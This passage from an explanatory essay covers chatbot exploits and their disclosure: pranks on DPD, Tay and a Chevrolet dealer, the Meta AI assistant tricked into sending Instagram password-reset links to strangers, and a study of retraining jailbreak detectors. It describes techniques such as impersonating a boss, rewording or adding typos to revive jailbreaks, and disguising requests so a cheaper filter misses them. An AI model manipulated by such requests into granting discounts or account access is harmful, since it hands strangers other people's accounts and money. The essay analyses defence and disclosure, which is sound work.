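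The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that groups news articles about the same event and uses AI to summarise and classify them. It can misclassify events, as its entry on Lenovo shows. The OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025) lists eleven articles and classes the event as an incident, meaning that harm has happened. The explanation given is less certain, stating that harm has occurred "or at least the vulnerability is actively exploitable". Ten of the articles are also labelled as incidents. The other is labelled as a hazard, meaning that harm was possible, which fits the evidence because nobody has reported a theft. Anyone counting incidents in the monitor would therefore count Lenovo's near miss as an attack.

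Databases built from news coverage also favour incidents that journalists like to write about. A funny exploit can prompt a dozen articles, while a flaw that someone reports privately and the company quietly fixes goes unrecorded unless the finder or the company publishes it. The databases don't show how often an exploit failed.

### When publicity helps and when it arms imitators

The main argument for publishing is that companies ignore private reports. Eurostar's handling of private reports in June and July 2025 supports this, though the testers got a response by privately messaging an executive, months before they published. Research on conventional software provides better evidence. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang (2010) studied how vendors released patches and found that public disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release one at any given moment. Vendors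 also responded faster to more serious flaws. Publicity may have a similar effect on a car dealer, which isn't a software vendor but also cares about its reputation.

Publicity also attracts attackers. According to O'Reilly's *Chatbots Breaking Bad*, someone on the forum 4chan posted a link to the bot within hours of Tay's release and urged other users to flood it with racist and misogynistic language.

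A rough calculation can compare reporting a flaw privately with posting it publicly. Suppose people who already know about the flaw make *q* attacks a day, and a private report gets it fixed in *D* days. Posting it raises attacks to *p* a day but gets it fixed in *d* days. Posting leads to fewer attacks only if *p* × *d* is less than *q* × *D*.

The roughly 3,000 attempts on Fullpath's bot can serve as an example value for *p* × *d*. If the private route takes 27 days, as it did at Lenovo, posting is better only if quiet attackers are making more than 111 attempts a day. If it takes 194 days, the time between Eurostar's first report and publication, 16 a day would be enough. These numbers are only illustrative, because a thief's attack does more damage than a joker's and should count for more, and a small shop's bot would attract a smaller crowd. But the case for telling the company first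 is clearly weaker when the company is slow or when there is evidence that criminals already know about the flaw.

For a harmless failure like the DPD poem, the finder might as well post it publicly. Imitators will produce more rude poems, but the company will suffer little beyond some embarrassment. The exception is a bot that posts in public, as Tay did.

When a bot gives away money or goods, the deployer deserves a warning before the finder publishes the exploit. A finder who waits a few days loses only the chance to post the joke first. The deadline can be short because the deployer can switch the bot off, or stop honouring its discounts, long before a proper fix is ready.

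Flaws that expose other people's accounts or data call for a private report and a firm publication date. If nobody answers, the finder can try another contact, as Munro did, or a coordinator such as CERT, and eventually publish a warning without the working prompt. Telling the company whether the flaw is already public also helps. The people who receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to set priorities, yet only two of the 12 systems, CERT's and Google's, include a question about it.

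Flaws that many small websites share are the hardest to publish. After a supplier releases a new version of a WordPress plugin, each website's owner may have to install it, and until then a detailed article would give attackers a list of targets. Kaya and colleagues referred to the plugins by number but explained the forgery flaw in full, so other researchers could learn from the work and suppliers could check their own products. However, the owner of a shop that used an unrepaired plugin couldn't tell from the study that the shop was at risk.

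## Whether companies fix the flaws

A company that learns of a flaw in its chatbot can switch the bot off, block the wording that exploited the flaw, remove the bot's ability to take actions, or retrain or redesign the system. Companies often combine these responses, which differ a lot in how fast they are and how much they fix.

Switching the bot off is the quickest response. A company can usually do it without help from the bot's supplier or the model developer, and it stops every version of the exploit at once. But customers lose the service, and the flaw will still be there if the company turns the same bot back on.

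A company that wants to block the known wording usually adds a line to the system prompt or a phrase to a filter. This can take minutes, and it stops people who copy the prompt from a screenshot, but anyone who rewords the request may still get through.

If the company removes the bot's ability to act, ordinary software enforces the limit. A bot without access to the refund system can't issue a refund, whatever a user types, though it might still promise one. But the company loses some of the automation it bought the bot for.

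Retraining changes how the model itself responds, but it is slow. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) note in *JailbreaksOverTime* that retraining a leading model is so expensive that the safety training of models in use is often months behind the latest jailbreaks. Redesigning the software around the model can be faster and remove some flaws completely. The supplier of the most popular chatbot plugin did this by moving the conversation history onto its own server.

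### What companies did after the famous incidents

The table covers the best-known pranks and the Instagram takeovers of 2026.

| Case | What the company did | Time to response | Whether the flaw returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tay, 2016** | Switched the bot off | Within 24 hours of its release | Microsoft briefly put Tay back online by mistake days later, and it malfunctioned in a different way |
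| **Remoteli.io, 2022** | Took the bot offline | About a day after the exploit spread | No repaired version known |
| **Chevrolet of Watsonville, 2023** | Added a guardrail, then disabled the chat | About a day for the first restrictions | Yes, a user got past the new guardrail |
| **DPD, 2024** | Disabled the AI part of its chat service and began to update it | Immediately, according to DPD | Not known |
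| **Taco Bell, 2025** | Kept the system running and reconsidered where to use it | Not known | Not known |
| **Instagram, 2026** | Disabled the tool and promised a fix before relaunch | The day Meta found the flaw, 44 days after the abuse began | Users disputed the first fix |

In five of the six cases, the company took the bot, or the AI part of it, offline. Taco Bell left its system online, perhaps because it was taking real orders at hundreds of restaurants and the order for 18,000 cups of water had cost the company little.

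Companies usually responded to the pranks within about a day, but mostly by switching something off rather than fixing the flaw. Watsonville is the only prank in the table where the public could test an attempted repair, and the repair failed. The Decoder reported that a user posed as Sam Altman, which was Colin Fraser's trick of impersonating a boss, repeated with a more senior one.

The last column has many gaps because few people retest a bot after a prank stops getting attention. A DPD customer could have asked the chatbot for another rude poem in March 2024, but a refusal would probably not have made the news.

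### The Instagram takeovers

Meta announced in March 2026 that it was giving Facebook and Instagram users an AI support assistant that could reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access to High-Profile Instagram Accounts*. Meta promised "Solutions, not just suggestions" on the assistant's product page.

A user who was locked out could ask the assistant to email a password reset link. Meta's software failed to check that the address was the one on file for the account, so a stranger could name someone else's account, give a new address, receive the link and set a new password. Quartz (2026) adds that Meta's support system treated a user's location as a sign that the user owned the account, and attackers could fake their location.

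The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) report that the breach occurred on 17 April, that Meta discovered it on 31 May, and that it affected 20,225 people, including 30 in Maine.

The true number may be lower. Meta counted accounts where someone had reset the password through the tool, the owner had not turned on two-factor authentication (a second login step, such as a code sent by text message), and an intruder had probably logged in. Some of the suspected intruders may have been the rightful owners, according to SecurityWeek. Android Authority's *Hackers used Meta AI to expose over 34,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) gives a much higher figure, but the official listing gives 20,225.

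The attackers wanted accounts with large audiences, which they could use to spread messages, and short usernames, which collectors buy. Hackers claimed that the short names they had stolen were worth more than half a million dollars (KrebsOnSecurity, 2026). They took over the accounts of Sephora and a senior member of the US Space Force, among others. News reports usually add the Obama White House account. Meta confirmed that it was hacked but disputed that the hackers used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

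### Whether the first fix worked

On Monday 1 June, Meta spokesman Andy Stone said the company had already fixed the problem. Koebler (2026), in *Meta AI product marketed as "boosting support and safety"*, reported that hackers in several Telegram channels also said the exploit had stopped working.

The next day, more users reported losing their accounts, and members of such channels claimed that the exploit still worked. According to Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked*, users of one channel said that Meta had removed only the "Get Support" button from the app. If so, people could no longer reach the assistant through the app, but a script could still send requests directly to Meta's servers.

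Meta described a much more thorough response in its *Incident Notification* (2026), a 5 June letter to Nebraska's attorney general. It wrote that, on the day it identified the attacks, it disabled the tool, removed the faulty code path from its live systems, and cancelled every reset link the tool had created through that path. It also made affected users pass a security check before logging in again.

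If Meta's letter is accurate, the story about the button is wrong. The reports on Tuesday could have innocent explanations. Some owners may have noticed only then that they had lost an account days earlier. Stone had warned that people might receive password reset notices or security questions as Meta secured accounts, and these could easily look like a new attack. Hackers selling stolen usernames had a reason to claim they could still get more.

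However, Jane Manchun Wong, who is known for finding unreleased features in apps, said someone had changed the password on her main account and hacked a second one after Meta announced the fix. Neither The Next Web nor Android Authority describes the obvious test of trying the exploit on one's own account. Meta's letter is more detailed, but Meta had an interest in appearing to have acted quickly.

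Wong also said that her second account had two-factor authentication. Meta wrote that this protection kept intruders out, and according to KrebsOnSecurity, the hackers who released a video of the exploit said the same. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* reports that attackers could request password resets even on accounts with two-factor authentication, so an owner might find the password changed even though nobody had logged in. This helps explain some of the confusion, but not how Wong's second account could have been hacked.

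Meta promised to fix the email address check before relaunching the tool, and to review similar recovery systems across its platforms. It didn't say who would test the fix.

### Whether the AI was at fault

Meta wrote in its letter that the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended", and blamed a bug in a separate code path for the missing check. Meta was largely right about where the repair belongs. The attackers got what they wanted by asking in plain words. Willison thought the attack hardly counted as prompt injection, and that the mistake was letting a support bot complete an account takeover in one go.

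A few lines of ordinary code can compare the address a user gives with the address on file and reject the request if they don't match, whatever language the user writes in and however convincing the story is. Meta could therefore fix this flaw completely, even though nobody knows how to make a model that can't be fooled by a false story.

Meta's explanation leaves out the company's decision to connect a chatbot to account recovery. Its staff could have found the bug by asking the chatbot to send a reset link to an address that wasn't on file, one of the first things a tester should try.

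Criminals have often fooled human agents, and Ian Goldin, a threat researcher quoted by KrebsOnSecurity, compares the AI bots to them for that reason. The Next Web is therefore too generous when it argues that a human agent would have checked the caller's identity. But a human agent who got the same odd request several hundred times a day might have told a colleague.

### What publicity changed

The abuse went on for about six weeks before Meta noticed. Instructions began to spread widely on Telegram on 31 May, the day Meta says it discovered the flaw. Meta hasn't explained how it found out, but the timing suggests it learned of the flaw from the Telegram posts or from the pro-Iranian images that hackers put on well-known accounts that weekend.

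Publicity probably ended the attacks, but it may also have caused many of them. The official total averages about 460 accounts a day over 44 days. If the attacks had been that steady, Meta could have limited the damage to about 3,200 accounts by finding the flaw within a week. But the daily number may have risen sharply once there was a video to follow. Meta hasn't published daily figures, so outsiders can't tell how many people lost their accounts during the final weekend.

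No private report to Meta from before 31 May is publicly known. The closest is a public warning, *Tell HN*, posted by a user called parable (2026) on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers. Addressing any Meta employees who might be reading, parable wrote that attackers had used the flaw for at least a few days to take more than 100 valuable accounts, and urged Meta to switch the feature off until there was a fix. The warning came around the same weekend, so it can't have saved Meta much time.

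There may have been earlier signs. Neowin's *People found a way to trick Meta's AI* dates the exploit to February and mentions complaints from people who had received password resets they never requested. Meta announced the assistant in March, so the February date is hard to explain unless some users had it earlier as a test. Neowin may also have confused the exploit with another Instagram flaw, since parable mentions one from February that exposed users' email addresses and phone numbers.

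The victims were the people most likely to report the flaw, but they told 404 Media they could not reach a human. A company that replaces its support staff with a bot loses the employees who would have received such reports.

Meta could have found the attacks without any complaints. In the same discussion, parable suggested searching for accounts whose usernames changed shortly after the AI had "recovered" them. An even simpler check would have been to count the reset links sent to addresses not on file, since even one should have triggered an alert.

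### Why blocking a phrase leaves the weakness

Meta's missing check was an ordinary bug that could be fixed in the usual way. Most of the pranks, however, depended on what people could get a model to write, and a company can't fix that by listing forbidden sentences.

If a prompt has ten important words and each has two good synonyms, swapping synonyms alone gives 3¹⁰, or 59,049, versions of it. Changing the word order, translating the prompt or inventing a new story would give more. A filter that looks for the original would miss nearly all of them. Shen and colleagues made a jailbreak that was losing its effect work again just by adding typos. Google's bounty staff doubt that they can ever block every jailbreak, because a model may have infinitely many.

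In an essay on prompt injection at Schneier on Security, Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan trace part of the problem to models' lack of what they call an interruption reflex. When a request feels wrong, a restaurant worker stops and asks the manager, but a model usually just answers. They think we may have to choose two of three qualities in an AI agent: speed, intelligence and security. For a drive-through, they would choose speed and security, with a model trained narrowly on food orders that passes everything else to a human.

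This would have stopped someone from getting a restaurant's bot to write code, but not the man who ordered 18,000 cups of water at Taco Bell, because his request was still a food order. Passing unusual requests to a human only helps if one is available, and Ashley Beauchamp provoked DPD's bot because he couldn't reach one.

A filter that is itself an AI model can recognise a reworded request by its meaning. But Clive Robinson, a regular commenter on Schneier's blog, points to research by cryptographers on the limits of such filters. Because a company has to run the filter on every message, it usually wants one that is cheaper and less capable than the main model. An attacker can then disguise a request so that the main model can work it out but the filter can't.

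Newer models resist the crudest attempts better. In tests by Kaya and colleagues, five OpenAI models never obeyed the off-topic request when it came as an ordinary customer's message. It is less clear how much further the models of 2026 have improved. The large rewards for universal jailbreaks suggest that they are hard to find. But OpenAI also pays for reliable hijacks of its agents, so it evidently thinks such attacks may still exist.

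The cases of Amazon's assistant and the British shop's bot suggest that ordinary deployments also remained easy to exploit in 2026. A small shop may be using an older or cheaper model than the ones the laboratories test, and even the best model can't verify from a message alone that the sender is the manager.

### Learning from the public's attacks

Companies can do better than blocking one phrase at a time by training a detector on the public's attacks. Piet and colleagues tested how well this works over ten months. Their detector was a small language model that classified each prompt as a jailbreak or a normal request before the chatbot answered.

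The test data contained 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 normal requests from February to December 2023. The normal requests came from real conversations with a chatbot. About 900 of the jailbreaks came from Shen and colleagues' collection, after the team had relabelled it by hand and removed thousands of unsuitable prompts.

The team simulated the other 3,000 jailbreaks. They took 76 single-message jailbreaks from 188 archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted jailbreaks and voted on them. For each day, they drew ten jailbreaks at random. Half the time they imitated a novice, who is likely to choose the jailbreak with the most votes, and half the time an experienced user, who follows the one gaining votes fastest. They added a different harmful question to each jailbreak they drew.

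Humans labelled only the first month of data. In one version, the team trained the detector on that month and never updated it. In another, the team retrained it every week on all the earlier data, using its own predictions as the labels for everything after the first month.

As jailbreaks changed over nine months, the share that the unchanged detector missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. At a setting where each version wrongly flagged 0.1% of normal requests, the unchanged detector caught 95.8% of the jailbreaks and the retrained one caught 99.7%. Retraining every week with human labels also gave 99.7%, but would be far too expensive in practice.

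If a chatbot received a million messages a day and 1,000 of them were jailbreaks, the unchanged detector would miss 42 jailbreaks and the retrained one would miss three. Each would also flag about 1,000 innocent messages, so about half of the flagged messages would be innocent. That's why the researchers cared so much about false alarms. At the more relaxed setting, a false alarm rate of 1%, a company would turn away about 10,000 innocent messages a day.

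The method depends on how well the detector is trained at the start. When humans labelled only the first week of data and the detector then retrained weekly on its own labels, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 99.8% when it used human labels, while wrongly flagging 0.3% of normal requests. With monthly retraining it caught 95.6%, almost the same as with no retraining. Retraining only on the half of the data that the detector was most uncertain about, to save money, also gave slightly worse results than not retraining.

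It also depends on new jailbreaks looking somewhat like old ones. The researchers tested the detector on two kinds of computer-generated attack it had never seen. Among the prompts that produced harmful answers, it caught only 10% of one kind and 14% of the other.

For such cases, the researchers built a second system that tests what a prompt does. If the chatbot gives a harmful answer, the system replaces the harmful question in the prompt with ten others, one at a time. If the resulting answers cover at least five different kinds of harm, it classifies the rest of the prompt as a general-purpose jailbreak. The system caught 51% and 79% of the harmful computer-generated attacks. On the main data, it caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that worked, with false alarms on 1% of normal requests, so the researchers suggest using it to flag new threats for human analysts.

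These results are good evidence that public attacks can improve a company's defences even when nobody reports them. The detector learns from the prompts people send, so it could also learn from prompts sent by a thief or a secretive Discord group. Retraining a small detector takes much less computing power than retraining the chatbot, which makes weekly updates practical.

The detector's success rates would probably be lower in real use. The 3,000 simulated prompts came from only 76 jailbreaks, an average of about 39 copies each, so the detector was often tested on text nearly identical to what it had already seen. Public jailbreaks do circulate as copies, but votes on a website are an imperfect guide to what people typed. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers don't know about the detector or try to avoid it, whereas the people attacking Fullpath's bot tried new approaches when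 old ones failed.

The study covers only jailbreaks that fit in a single message and work for many harmful questions, unlike most of the pranks on companies' chatbots. The British customer needed about an hour of conversation to get an 80% discount. The one-dollar Tahoe involved no harmful content, so neither system would probably have flagged it. A car dealer could train a detector on attempts to get free cars, but somebody would first have to decide which conversations count as attempts and which are just haggling.

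### Whether one company's embarrassment teaches others

The public record isn't encouraging. The Watsonville story had been in the news for weeks when DPD's bot wrote its poem. More than two years later, a British shop still had a bot that would make up discounts. Schneier and Raghavan warned in January 2026 that prompt injection gets worse when companies give AI systems tools and independence, and two months later Meta announced an assistant that could reset passwords.

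A company can have an incident like these even if it learned from earlier ones. DPD blamed a faulty update, which could have happened even if everyone there had read about the Tahoe incident in Watsonville. A list of incidents also includes only the companies that didn't learn or were unlucky. A bank that read about Watsonville and decided not to give its bot access to accounts would produce no screenshot or article.

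The evidence of learning within a company is better. Meta said it would look for similar problems in its other recovery systems, and this week in security's *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* reports that the search includes other chatbots. But according to Android Authority, Meta paused only the recovery tool and continued its wider AI plans.

The owner of a small shop might read about Instagram and not see the connection to a bot that answers questions about candles, but the owner doesn't need to if the supplier of the shop's plugin does.

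Companies publish very little about their repairs, which limits what other companies can learn from them. DPD never explained publicly what it changed. Fullpath counted the attempts on its bot but published no before-and-after test of its new restrictions. Even when someone reports a flaw, the record can be misleading. In *I Found a Bug That Exposed Private Instagram Posts to Anyone*, Banga says Meta quietly fixed an ordinary Instagram bug within 48 hours of his report in 2025, then closed the case as "Not Applicable". This is his own account, and he has asked other researchers to check it. If he's right, anyone counting Meta's repairs from its accepted reports would miss that one.

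The public knows the dates of the Instagram breach, the number of victims and Meta's explanation of the cause largely because American states require companies to report breaches of personal data. A chatbot that writes a rude poem or invents a discount exposes nobody's data, so these rules don't require its deployer to report it. Even for data breaches, Maine's reporting form has spaces for when the breach happened, when the company discovered it and when it told its customers, but not for when it fixed the flaw.
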